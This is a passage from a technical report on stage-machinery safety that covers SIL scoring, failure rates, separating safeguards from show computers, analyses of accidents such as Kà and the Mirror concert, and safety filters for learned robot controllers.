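A small change in one score can change the required SIL. Suppose the designer of the loudspeaker hoist decided the riggers were good at keeping people away and lowered the probability score from 5 to 3. The class would be 7, and the hold-to-run control would need no SIL. If the designer instead thought poor lighting made the load harder to avoid and raised the avoidance score from 1 to 3, the class would be 11 and the control would need SIL 2.

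CEN's own examples are open to this kind of dispute. For the studio lighting hoist that catches on scenery, CEN sets the probability at 3 but comments that it is "not rare" for objects to get caught. A score of 5 would have raised the overload protection from SIL 1 to SIL 2. CEN also gives conflicting instructions for this score, asking designers in one annex to ignore the protective effect of the safety system and in the next to assume that safety functions are present.

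The required reliability can depend on the method too. CEN also accepts the method in EN ISO 13849-1, which sets a performance level (PL) from a to e based on whether the injury would be serious, whether exposure is frequent and whether people could avoid the harm. The two methods give equivalent results for the loudspeaker hoist (PL c, corresponding to SIL 1) and the three winches (PL e, corresponding to SIL 3). They differ if spotters with enabling devices justify treating the winch hazard as avoidable. The requirement under EN ISO 13849-1 then falls to PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. In the SIL matrix, the class falls from 15 to 11, but the requirement remains SIL 3.

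Better data could settle some of these disputes, but little exists. CEN acknowledges that the probabilities are mostly unknown or hard to identify, and describes the EN ISO 13849-1 method as qualitative. ESTA warns that designers of a new machine, or of a new use for one, often have "little reliable accident data". It recommends using experience and intuition, arguing that not trying to assess the risk would neglect a basic duty of care. Lichter adds that the scores in the general standards were written mainly for factory machines such as punch presses and conveyor belts. EN 17206 adjusts them for the stage, but that adjustment also relies on expert judgement.

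ESTA says the details of its risk table matter little as long as people identify the hazards and deal with them in a reasonable order. Its draft contains two versions of the table, and a score of 4 is moderate risk in one and acceptable in the other. This inconsistency may be harmless when the scores only set priorities, but it is harder to excuse in CEN's matrix, where a one-point difference can change the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

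The scores also cannot show how much a learned controller changes the risk, because stage machines normally have the maximum probability score of 5 already. CEN lists the predictability of the machine's behaviour among the factors in that score, so a controller that chose its own movements should also score 5.

### What each level permits

A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. *Safety of machinery* (2023), guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from working when required or makes it less likely to work. A limit switch that jams closed has failed dangerously, but a broken electrical cable is only a nuisance because it stops the hoist.

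EN 62061 sets the permitted rates. The table converts the highest rate in each band into an average time between dangerous failures, assuming the machine is on all year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the highest rate | Corresponding PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10 | 11 years | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years | d |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years | e |

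These times are for one function on one machine. If a theatre has 50 hoists, each with a function that only just meets SIL 3, one will fail dangerously about every 23 years. If the functions only just met SIL 1, the theatre would have more than four such failures a year.

A dangerous failure leads to an accident only if something happens that requires the function, an event engineers call a demand. EN 61508, the parent standard of EN 62061, treats a function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. The designer must then limit the probability that the function fails on demand, which for SIL 3 must be below one in a thousand. If demands are more frequent, the function is high-demand and the hourly rates in the table apply. These rates also apply to continuous operation, in which the function keeps the machine safe all the time and its failure can itself create the hazard.

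An example shows why there are two measures. Suppose a limit switch fails dangerously at an average rate of once per million hours, and a technician tests it once a year. At a random moment, the chance that it has already failed is about 0.4%. If the switch has to stop the hoist once in ten years, the hoist will overrun a failed switch about once in 2,300 years. If it has to stop the hoist every day, the hoist will overrun within a day of each failure, or about once in 114 years. That is twenty times the accident rate with the same switch. A learned controller could increase the risk in this way if it repeatedly ran the hoist to the end of its travel.

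On stage, an operator may release a hold-to-run control dozens of times a night, while an ultimate limit may not act for years. IEC has a separate category for functions like the ultimate limit, which rarely operate but which designers build to the high-demand rules. IEC counts as demands only the events that would cause harm without the function, so a safeguard may trip more often than its demand rate suggests. IEC defines no demand mode for an emergency stop, and designers usually use the mode of the machine's other functions.

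### Two channels and the causes they share

A safety function includes everything from the sensor to the contacts that cut the power, and the failure rates of those parts add up. Suppose a limit switch has 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, the safety controller has 0.01 and the contactors have 0.03. The total is 0.54, so the function meets only SIL 2, even if the controller was sold as a SIL 3 device.

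Lichter sums up the two usual remedies as "make it bigger" and "use two". The second is redundancy. Suppose a contactor has two dangerous failures per million hours, which meets SIL 1. The designer adds an identical contactor in series, so that either can cut the power, and a technician tests both once a year. Each has about a 1.75% chance of failing dangerously during the year. If they fail independently, the chance that both do is about 0.03%, or 0.035 failures per million hours, which is well within the SIL 3 band.

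Self-checking shortens the time one contactor can be faulty without anyone knowing. For example, small auxiliary contacts linked to the main ones can show, before each start, whether both contactors opened after the last movement. If one did not, the control system does not let the hoist start. Checking daily instead of yearly gives the second contactor far less time to fail while the first is faulty, which makes independent double failures about 365 times rarer. IEC defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, so a test with 90% coverage misses one dangerous failure in ten.

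These figures assume that the two contactors fail for unrelated reasons. But a power surge could weld both, a leaking pipe could flood the cabinet they share, or a technician could fit two of the same unsuitable type. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both contactors, those shared failures alone come to 0.2 per million hours, which puts the pair in the SIL 2 band. Daily checks hardly improve this, because both contactors fail at once, leaving no earlier fault for a check to find. It would help more to use two different methods of cutting the power, such as a contactor and the drive's safe torque off input, and to keep their wiring apart.

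IEC distinguishes random failures, which occur in hardware, from systematic failures, which can occur in hardware or software. The calculations above cover only random failures. Reducing systematic failures takes careful design, review and testing, and CEN requires both the manufacturer and the integrator to have a management system for this work. Running two copies of a learned controller and comparing their outputs would detect a broken processor, but not a mistake in the software, because both copies would share it. For example, both could misread the same camera image in the same way.

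### Keeping the show computer away from the safeguards

None of these calculations includes the show computer. They can leave it out because CEN's separation rule prohibits a program without safety tasks from affecting whether a safety device works, and otherwise sets no particular requirements for it.

The designer of the three winches assumed that dangerous events were very likely and did not count on the computer to prevent them. The safeguards therefore have to be good enough even if the computer often makes mistakes. Keeping safety functions out of the show computer may also save work, because operators change cues throughout rehearsals and the crew might otherwise have to validate the computer again after such changes.

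Under this rule, a limit switch can't be wired only to the show computer, because the switch would have no effect if the program froze. An engineer can check the wiring by making the computer command full speed continuously and triggering each safeguard in turn, in a test area with nobody nearby.

A shared sensor can be a less obvious connection between the show computer and the safety controller. The show computer may read the same encoder, but it must not be able to change the encoder's zero position. If it could, it might shift a travel limit by several metres while every part of the safety system worked normally.

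The same applies to settings. A safety controller stores maximum speeds, load limits, end positions and how long a mute lasts. If the show computer can change these values over a network, it can make the safeguards useless without any change to the wiring. CEN requires programmable controllers to prevent unauthorised people from changing the program memory. It also requires a SIL or PL for any function that could affect safety in the future. On a strict reading, that would include a network connection through which the show computer could change a speed limit, even if it never has.

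The separation rule is difficult to apply because some safeguards need information from the show computer. Synchronisation monitoring needs the list of winches in the group, and protection against position deviation needs the intended path. CEN requires a feedback signal to confirm that a selection has succeeded, but does not explain how these functions fit with the separation rule. One solution would be for the safety controller to show the operator which winches it has registered, and to block any change to the group while the load is off the ground.

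The exemption also ends if the show computer takes on a safety task. For example, if a software rule in the show computer is the only thing that stops a wagon from rolling into an open pit, that rule is a safety function and the computer has to meet the required SIL.

### Tests, inspections and changes

A SIL calculation assumes that the parts are in good condition and that somebody finds hidden faults in time. Most of the formulas also assume a constant failure rate. According to the IEC, electronics typically have a constant failure rate, but mechanical parts generally need a different statistical model. A brake lining, for example, becomes more likely to fail as it wears.

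ESTA requires hoist tests after installation and after any mishap, repair or modification. The hoist has to move its full rated load at its minimum and maximum speeds. The testers check each load securing device separately. They also make emergency stops at full load and maximum speed in both directions, and ESTA advises them to watch the building as well as the hoist.

If a drive's counterweight balances most of a full load, the motor and brakes may have to work harder when the batten is empty than when it is fully loaded. CEN therefore requires testers to choose the load and direction that put the greatest strain on the drive.

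After that, ESTA requires an inspection at least once a year. A qualified person looks for wear and damage, runs the hoist through its full range of travel and speeds, and checks the controls and emergency stops. The yearly inspection is less demanding than the first tests. In ESTA's sample procedure, the inspector confirms that the brakes stop the machine when the operator releases the control, but does not have to test them under a full load. A worn brake could pass with an empty batten and still slip under heavy scenery.

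The sample procedure also allows the inspector to examine only 20% of the rope terminations in a set. In a set of ten with one faulty termination, an inspector who examines two has a one in five chance of finding the fault. CEN accepts regular inspection as protection against brake failure only where someone can show that the inspection meets the required SIL or PL. The alternatives include automatic brake tests and sensors that monitor the brake's air gap.

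Testing one safeguard can require disabling another. A technician has to override the initial limit to reach the ultimate limit, and may have to override the load limit to test a brake. CEN therefore requires that a machine in test mode accept only the commands needed for the test.

CEN distinguishes between replacing a part with one of the same specification and making a substantial change, such as modifying the control system, drives or brakes. After a substantial change, the machine has to pass new tests before it can return to service, and an examiner decides how extensive they must be. A new cue is presumably not a substantial change, because the design of the machine stays the same. An update to a learned controller is harder to classify, because it might alter every movement without changing any physical part.

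If the designer has followed the separation rule, such an update cannot weaken the safeguards directly, but it can wear them out. ESTA's 340 kg example hoist must rest for 15 minutes after two cycles under full load. An updated controller that moved the hoist more often could overheat the motor, and one that caused more emergency stops could wear out the brakes well before the next yearly inspection. The theatre would then have to enforce the rest periods independently of the controller and base the inspection dates on how much the hoist had worked.

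## What stage accidents show about the safeguards

Designers score hazards largely by judgement because they have little accident data. A few well-documented accidents make it possible to compare each safeguard with something that went wrong, though they cannot supply failure rates. In some, a mechanical part broke. In others, a person was unsecured or in the wrong place, or somebody had stated the wrong load. A control system can also command the wrong movement, and this cause matters most for a learned controller.

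### A floor that was not where it should have been

*Spider-Man: Turn Off the Dark*, a Broadway musical, flew its performers with a computer-controlled system. On 25 September 2010 a performer was supposed to land on a platform, but it was out of position and the performer hit the ground in front of it. The same thing happened in October. On 20 December the stunt double Christopher Tierney fell from a 9-metre platform because nobody had properly anchored his tether.

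In *FYI*, the theatre blogger labricoleuse (2011) reprinted the citations later issued by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. OSHA did not blame the computer for either landing. A winch can follow its cue exactly and still carry a performer to a spot where the platform is missing.

OSHA recommended that someone visually check that the tethers were anchored and the platforms set before the stage manager approved the flight. This is an interlock with a person in place of the sensor. A position switch could do the same job for the platform by blocking the winches until the platform was in place. The tether is harder to safeguard this way, because a switch in the anchor could block a cue if the hook was open but could not stop a performer from stepping off an edge.

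The production knew about the risk before Tierney's fall. Five weeks earlier, the producers had told regulators that they would hire an independent safety expert and rehearse the understudies more, according to WNYC's *'Spider-Man' Takes Safety Precautions* (2010). Associated Press (2011) reported that New York State's labour department later issued two violations. OSHA proposed fines of $12,600, which CBS News called a tiny percentage of the show's weekly costs. TheaterMania reported that the production introduced new procedures after the accidents.

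A missing floor also injured a dancer in Hong Kong in July 2022, during rehearsals for a concert by the boy band Mirror. Part of the stage failed to rise to floor level, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023), and the dancer fell two to three metres. CEN's barrier rule keeps a lift from descending too far until a barrier is in place, but this lift had not come up. An interlock could have stopped another machine that depended on the platform, but to stop a dancer, the crew would have needed a barrier that stayed closed until the platform arrived, or a signal that halted the rehearsal.

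### Too fast for the last few metres

In a battle scene in *Kà*, a Cirque du Soleil show in Las Vegas, the defeated warriors flew backwards up a vertical stage and left by a catwalk. Each performer hung from a wire rope and used a joystick to control the speed of the ascent, which could reach 3.4 metres per second. On 29 June 2013 Sarah Guillot-Guyard, who was performing the role for only the second time, hit the catwalk on the way up. The rope came out of its pulley, scraped against a sharp edge and broke, and she fell 29 metres to her death.

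Performers had hit the catwalk before. *Injuries Put Safety in Spotlight at Cirque du Soleil*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Berzon and Maremont (2015), describes two measures that Cirque had added in response. Technicians below watched the ropes and were supposed to press an emergency switch if they saw trouble. Riggers on the catwalk were supposed to lean out and push the ropes clear of it. On the night of the accident, Guillot-Guyard's rigger was still clipping on his harness.

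The technicians below had very little time to react. At 3.4 metres per second, a performer covers the last two metres in about 0.6 seconds, less than an alert person's reaction time of about 0.7 seconds. After the technician reacted, the winch would need another 3.5 metres to stop, given the delay and deceleration assumed in the earlier stopping examples. The technician would therefore have had to see the problem when the performer was still almost 6 metres below the catwalk.

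A travel limit would not have solved this, because performers had to rise past the edge of the catwalk to land on it, so the obstruction was within the permitted range. A speed limit that tightened near the catwalk could have done much more. Under the same assumptions, the limit could be 3.4 metres per second at 3.5 metres from the catwalk, but only about 1.6 metres per second at 1 metre. The performer could still hit the structure, but halving the speed of an impact removes three quarters of its energy.

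Investigators and the company disagreed about the role of speed. Nevada's state regulator found that the rapid ascent led to the severed rope, according to Williams (2013), in *OSHA Officials Conclude Fatality Investigation of Cirque du Soleil Performer Sarah Guillot-Guyard*. Calum Pearson, a Cirque vice president, told the Associated Press (2014) that existing controls already limited how fast performers could rise. Cirque said the force of the impact made the pulley collapse, which moved the rope to a point where it was pinched and cut. Both accounts may be right, since a speed within the winch's limit can still be too high just below a catwalk.

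Once the rope was against a sharp edge, its strength margin offered little protection, and the brake could not help because it was at the other end of the severed rope.

The regulator proposed six citations against Cirque, including one for failing to keep employees from hitting the overhead grid and another for inadequate training. Cirque contested them, and the fine for the serious ones fell from $21,000 to $7,000.

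After its own investigation, Cirque concluded that its procedures had relied too much on what performers and technicians did and too little on engineering. The company spent $500,000 on new safety systems before bringing the scene back in December 2014. It cut the number of performers from 16 to 13, had them face upwards on the way out, and replaced the pulley with a larger one bolted to steel beams. The performers still control most of their movements, but the final exit is automatic. The new equipment keeps them from approaching the catwalk too quickly, and a backup program monitors the winch's main software.

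In this case the company made the scene safer by giving the computer more control. The computer can repeat an ascent that people have already checked, whereas a performer with a joystick makes a slightly different one every night. A learned controller that worked out each ascent during the show would be more like the performer, because its ascents could also vary.

A net might have saved Guillot-Guyard, regardless of what caused the fall. Cirque's technicians had discussed nets before the show opened and decided that the harnesses made them unnecessary. Nicolas Panet-Raymond, the company's safety director, said that nets might also make people less careful with the harnesses and take staff away from watching the performers. That concern is reasonable, but in this case the people who were supposed to be watching could hardly have acted in time.

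Nets and mats also have to match the current version of the scene. *Company fined as stunt performer sustains life-changing injuries*, from the British regulator HSE, describes a fall on the set of a *Fast and Furious* film. The set and the stunt had changed, but the company had not extended the crash mats. It was fined £800,000.

### Pounds and kilograms

Three days after the rehearsal fall in Hong Kong, one of the six LED screens hanging above the Mirror stage dropped onto it during a performance. The four-by-four-metre screen hit two dancers and left one of them paralysed.

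Somebody had entered the screen's weight in the load table as 500 pounds instead of 500 kilograms. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Panel on Home Affairs, Culture and Sports* (2022) quotes the official investigation's finding that, at 500 pounds (227 kg), the suspension could have met the widely accepted safety factor of 8 to 10 for loads above performers. The screen actually weighed 520 kg, which reduced the factor to 4.2.

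A sound rope with a factor of 4.2 can still hold its load, and this one held until the fourth show even though it was defective. Eric Lim, a materials expert on the government's task force, told RTHK (2022) that its wires were 20% weaker than normal and that some were damaged. A rope guard, which should keep the rope steady, was also pressing on it. These defects and the extra weight caused the metal to fatigue quickly.

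When the rope on one side of the screen snapped at the Mirror concert in Hong Kong, the other side did not hold. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police arrest 5 over falling screen at Mirror concert*, the task force found that the other side was missing a turnbuckle, an adjustable connector that could have prevented the total collapse. The official causes also included the design of the eyebolt installation. The suspension therefore failed CEN's basic requirement that a single fault must not bring down the load.

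A load sensor could have caught the wrong weight. If its limit had been set to the declared 227 kg, it would have stopped the hoist at CEN's threshold of 1.2 times the limit, about 272 kg. The hoist could not have lifted a 520 kg screen, and the crew would have had to find out why. The sensor would not have helped if its limit had been based on the hoist's capacity and that capacity was high enough to lift the screen. It also could not have detected fatigue, because it measures the same load on a worn rope as on a new one until the rope breaks.

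The error extended well beyond one screen. According to The Standard's *Stage engineering firm staff denies intent to mislead*, prosecutors said the contractor had declared 12,000 pounds of hanging equipment when the actual weight was 50,000. Police at first suspected that the contractor had understated the weights to get faster approval. In May 2025 a judge acquitted three defendants of conspiracy to defraud. RTHK's *Three acquitted of fraud over ill-fated Mirror concert* (2025) reports that the judge found significant errors in the forms but no evidence that the defendants knew of them, and that the judge blamed a separate company that was supposed to check the forms.

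Several people can review a load calculation and all approve it if they start from the same wrong weight, just as two contactors can both fail if they share a fault. One person with a load cell would find the mistake in minutes.

Physical checks were weak too. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the installer, Hip Hing Loong, relied on staff to inspect the screens visually and did not have a qualified engineer test them. One of the screens had a problem in a test run on the morning of the accident. Security cameras recorded workers adjusting the screen and a steel rope hours before the screen fell, and police found no evidence that an engineer had checked their work. ESTA's rule that a hoist must be retested after a repair or modification addresses this situation.

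A magistrate fined Hip Hing Loong HK$420,000 for safety offences, and two other companies paid HK$352,000 between them. The Hong Kong government's *Report on concert incident released* (2022) recommended documentary proof of weights, certificates for wire ropes and load tests for all moving or lifting machinery. Load tests may be the least useful of these against fatigue, because a rope that survived three shows would probably have passed a load test on the first day. An interim rule requiring a competent person to inspect the machinery every day is better suited to damage that develops during a run.

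### Two accidents with less evidence

At the end of May 2007, a moving stage trapped the actor Adam Salter's leg during a preview of *The Lord of the Rings* at the Theatre Royal Drury Lane in London. LSi Online described the stage as a large hydraulic machine that could revolve and be raised or lowered in sections. Playbill reported that Salter went to hospital for surgery, and Deseret News reported that the producers cancelled two previews while the creative team looked at modifying the staging. It is unclear from these reports whether a section moved at the wrong time or Salter was standing in the wrong place.

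A pressure-sensitive strip is the obvious safeguard against this kind of injury, but it works only if the platform stops before the strip is fully compressed. Suppose a rising section starts to slow 0.1 seconds after contact and decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. At 0.3 metres per second, it travels about 5 centimetres after touching a leg, which a thick strip could absorb, but at 0.5 metres per second it travels about 11 centimetres. On a faster stage, the designer would have to keep people away from the gap or close it.

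Olivier Rochette, a technician on Cirque du Soleil's *Luzia*, died in San Francisco in November 2016. The Los Angeles Times article *Son of Cirque du Soleil founder killed in preshow accident* (2016) reported that a telescopic aerial work platform struck him before the show. FastDOL's *CIRQUE DU SOLEIL AMERICA INC*, a compilation of US enforcement records, lists a San Francisco inspection with one fatality, six violations and $46,500 in penalties. This kind of platform is a separate mobile machine, so limits and interlocks on the show's own machinery would not have affected it.

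### Which accidents a limit or interlock could have caught

| Accident | Main cause | Could a limit or interlock have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Spider-Man*, landings | Platform out of position | Yes, by blocking the flight until the platform was in place |
| *Spider-Man*, Tierney's fall | Tether not anchored | Only in part; a sensor could withhold a cue but not stop a step |
| *Kà* | Performer hit a catwalk, then the rope left its pulley | A lower speed limit near the catwalk could have softened or prevented the impact |
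| Mirror, rehearsal | Part of the stage did not rise | Not by stopping machines; a barrier could have kept the dancer back |
| Mirror, screen | Wrong weight, fatigued rope, no effective second support | A load limit could have caught the weight but not the fatigue |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Leg trapped; reason not reported | Possibly, with a sensor at the edge of a slow platform |
| *Luzia* | Mobile work platform struck a technician | Not by the stage control system |

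The categories overlap. In *Kà* a mechanical part failed, but only after a person had hit a structure at speed. The Mirror screen fell because of a worn rope and a wrong number, and it might have stayed up if there had been only one of these problems.

In none of these cases did officials find that a show computer had caused the accident by commanding the wrong movement. Such commands could still be common or dangerous, because when a bad cue drives a batten into a limit switch and the switch stops it, nobody is hurt and no regulator investigates. These accidents are also not a fair sample of what goes wrong on stage, since they are well known because the injuries were severe or the shows were famous. They are not enough to establish whether the codes work, especially since several of the failures involved conditions that the codes already prohibit.

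Other serious accidents in the industry involve no moving machinery, so even perfect control of the machinery would not have prevented them. In 2018 the rigger Russell Bowry fell 10 metres through the roof of a rehearsal stage that a team was building, and later died. The British company involved was fined £16,000, according to HSE. At the Soho Theatre in London, a stagehand opened a door that had once led to a balcony, stepped out and fell about 3 metres. The theatre had identified the door as a risk a month earlier, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell, but had not locked it or put up a warning.

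### What injury statistics leave out

Berzon and Maremont found that *Kà* had 56.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2012, four times the rate for professional sports teams and more than five times the rate for construction. With the equivalent of 101 full-time workers, the show had about 57 injuries. Most injuries at Cirque are strains and similar problems, which have more to do with acrobatics than with winches.

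The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *OSHA previously investigated ‘Ka,’ no violations reported* quotes a more favourable study, which concluded that most circus injuries are minor and that serious ones are less frequent than in many American college sports. This is compatible with the previous result, which counts every injury that a medical professional diagnosed, because the study separates out the serious ones. Neither counts accidents caused by stage machinery.

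National figures do not supply the missing data, because US statistics combine circuses with other amusement and recreation companies, and FastDOL lists Cirque's San Francisco employer under dance companies. Companies' own records may be incomplete too. One of the citations Nevada proposed after the *Kà* accident was for an injury log that left out the object or substance that had hurt people. The omission prevented the company from spotting trends, and nobody could use the log to count, for example, how many workers were hit by a catwalk.

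Rates per worker also don't account for how often each worker is exposed to a hazard. Pearson said that a film stunt performer might do a certain kind of high fall eight or nine times a year, while a performer in *Kà* did it 465 times. If each fall were equally dangerous, the *Kà* performer would be injured about 55 times as often. To compare the safety of the falls themselves, or of hoists and turntables, one would have to divide the number of accidents by the number of movements.

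Even a theatre that counted its movements would need a very long record to show that serious accidents are rare. If the chance of a serious accident is p per movement, the chance of having none in n movements is roughly e^(−np), which is about 5% when np is 3. A clean record of n movements therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3/n. A show with 100 powered movements per performance and 465 performances a year makes 46,500 movements, so one year without a serious accident would rule out only rates above about one in 15,500. To rule out rates above one in a million, the show would have to run for about 65 years without a serious accident or any change that altered the risk.

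Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could provide evidence sooner. Before Guillot-Guyard's death, Cirque looked for the root causes of serious injuries but not of near misses. It has since required its shows to report and investigate accidents that nearly cause injury or death. By April 2015, *Kà* had not reported any. The new equipment may have eliminated them, or the crew may not have been reporting them.

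## Putting a learned robot controller above independent safeguards

Engineers can design a robot's control system like a stage hoist's, with a learned controller in place of the show computer and separate safeguards beneath it. Theatres have already put industrial robots among performers, although those robots normally repeat programmed movements.

### Robot arms on stage

On Bon Jovi's 2010 tour, five robot arms carried LED panels measuring about 1.8 by 2.7 metres and moved them in time with the music, according to their maker, ABB (2010). In Stockholm, the choreographer Fredrik Rydman danced a duet with a 900 kg ABB robot. Zimmer Group's *How Kawasaki robots with Zimmer grippers caused a theater sensation* describes two robots that plant a small forest of artificial trees during a play at Hamburg's Thalia Theatre. At the Staatstheater Augsburg, 17 dancers performed with a type of robot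 that usually welds or stacks goods, according to KUKA's *Virtual reality ballet in 360 degrees* (2021).

No full guarding plan for any of these shows appears to be public. The layout provided some of the protection, since the Bon Jovi robots stood towards the back of the stage and the Augsburg audience watched from home through virtual reality glasses. A duet allows much less distance, so Rydman presumably relied on rehearsal and on a robot that repeated the same path every night.

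Rehearsal helps less when the robot's path varies. Performing Robots, a project at Utrecht University, looked at how people could safely move a KUKA arm by hand in a theatre. Rick van Dugteren, a speaker at the project's event, said that doing this on stage with other performers would need extra software, for example to stop the robot based on its speed or its distance from people. A robot with a learned controller needs the same protection because its path can also differ each time.

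### Speed, distance and force

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in Part 1 and the finished installation in Part 2. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, as ANSI notes.

The new edition divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, explains that very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, usually need only PL b for their controls. All other robots have to meet the higher requirements. Part 2 now includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. They allow three methods:

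- In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before it can touch anybody.
- Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it weak enough not to injure.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has built a separation system that projects a line of light around the robot. Cameras compare the line with how it should look. If a hand interrupts the line, the robot slows or stops. The line moves with the robot, so the protected area can be smaller than a fixed fence would need.

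The required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stands still. If the robot slows at a steady rate, the distance is

S = v<sub>p</sub>(t<sub>r</sub> + t<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>r</sub> + v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>s</sub>/2 + C

where v<sub>p</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, t<sub>r</sub> is the reaction time, t<sub>s</sub> is the stopping time and C is an allowance for measurement error. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowance is 0.1 metres. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. With the allowance, the total is 0.99 metres.

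| Case | Person's speed | Robot's speed | Reaction time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.6 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.99 m |
| Slower robot, same braking rate | 1.6 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.41 m |
| Slower sensors | 1.6 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.51 m |
| Running performer | 4 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.95 m |

A distance that protects a factory worker who walks past may therefore be only half of what a running dancer needs.

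If the task requires contact, the designer has to limit its force and pressure instead. A force of 100 N produces a tenth as much pressure through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres as through an edge of 1 square centimetre. The limits therefore depend on the robot's shape and the part of the body it might hit.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) limits the robot's kinetic energy to 0.265 joules for a blow to a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules if the robot could trap the hand, and 0.001 joules near an eye. If the moving parts act like a mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.5, 0.12 and 0.03 metres per second. The lowest speed is slow enough for feeding somebody with a fork, which was one of the tasks in the experiment.

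### One dangerous command

Suppose a robot arm is planting trees on a stage, as in Hamburg, but a learned controller chooses its movements. A dancer stops on the wrong mark, 2 metres from the gripper, and the controller commands the gripper to move straight towards the dancer at 1.5 metres per second.

The command first passes through a filter, a program that checks each movement and corrects it if necessary. The filter keeps the arm at least 1 metre from people by capping its speed, in metres per second, at twice its distance in metres from that boundary. At 2 metres from the dancer, the cap is 2 metres per second, so the command goes through unchanged. At 1.5 metres, the cap is 1 metre per second, and the arm begins to slow down. If the dancer stands still, the arm creeps towards the 1-metre boundary but does not cross it.

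Now suppose a newly planted tree hides the dancer from the filter's cameras. The filter passes the full command of 1.5 metres per second to the drive. The drive limits the speed to 1 metre per second but cannot detect people, so the arm approaches the dancer at that speed.

The safety controller has a separate laser scanner, mounted where the tree does not block it. When the scanner measures 0.99 metres between the arm and the dancer, the safety controller triggers a stop. The arm travels another 0.25 metres and comes to rest 0.74 metres from the dancer. Safe torque off then disables the motors and the brakes close. If the arm does not slow down as it should, the safety controller removes the torque immediately and the brakes alone have to stop the arm.

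The scanner helps only because the tree does not also block its view of the dancer. The separation rule for show computers applies here too, so the learned controller must not be able to change the safety controller's settings.

### A simple controller that takes over

The filter must have a fallback action for when it rejects a command. In runtime assurance, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over from a complex one that they cannot verify. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes most existing filters as all-or-nothing. They let the learned command through while a safety margin is large enough, and substitute a safe action when it is not.

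Römer and colleagues use a stopping movement as the simple controller. Their robot runs a policy, which is the usual term in robotics for a learned controller. The policy outputs a short series of movements at a time, and the filter turns the series into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, it then performs the following check:

1. It takes the next small piece of the path and adds a stop along the same path.
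2. It calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot has stopped.
3. If the two sets of positions do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Where the task permits contact, an overlap is acceptable if the robot's energy would be low enough.
4. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed.

The proof works by induction. The robot starts in a safe position with a verified stop available. At each step, it either obtains a new verified stop or carries out the one it already has. It therefore always has a safe way to stop, whatever the policy outputs.

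This guarantee holds only if the filter receives everybody's position with a known maximum error and delay, people stay within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration, and the robot follows its planned path closely. If the designer assumed a walking speed and a dancer leaps, the calculated set of positions is too small and the proof no longer applies.

### A speed cap that shrinks with distance

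A control barrier function is a mathematical rule that lets a filter adjust a command rather than replace it. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to a wall. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

which means that h may shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left. If α is 2 per second, the speed towards the wall may not exceed 2 per second times the distance. At 0.5 metres the cap is 1 metre per second, and at 0.25 metres it is 0.5 metres per second. The robot keeps slowing down as it approaches and never quite reaches the wall.

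When a command breaks the rule, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies the rule. If the robot is heading diagonally towards the wall, the filter reduces only the part of the movement that brings the robot closer to it. The robot can still move along the wall, so it may still finish its task.

The simple rule assumes that the robot can brake hard enough. At 2 metres from the wall it permits 4 metres per second, and following the cap from there requires braking at 8 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A fixed speed limit solves this problem, which is one reason to have limits in the drive as well as a filter. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption directly: its guarantee extends to the physical robot only if the motors follow the commanded speeds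 closely enough.

The rule also depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.1 metres, the filter lets the robot hit the wall at up to 0.2 metres per second. Moving people are harder to avoid than walls. If a person half a metre away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the rule requires the robot to retreat at 0.6 metres per second, and it may have nowhere to go. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a fast obstacle can require the robot to exceed its speed limits.

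Sensing is often the weak point in experiments. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the exact positions of obstacles with filters that relied on camera images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but collision rates with the image-based filters remained high in an object-grabbing task and a wiping task.

Calculations take longer with a more detailed map of the surroundings. In Wilkinson and colleagues' system, a complete calculation took 6.5 milliseconds with a map divided into 3-centimetre cells, but 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 42 centimetres in that time. They used the fine map only around the task and the coarse one elsewhere, which cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

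### Three experiments with filters

Recent experiments apply these filters to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tests define "unsafe" differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

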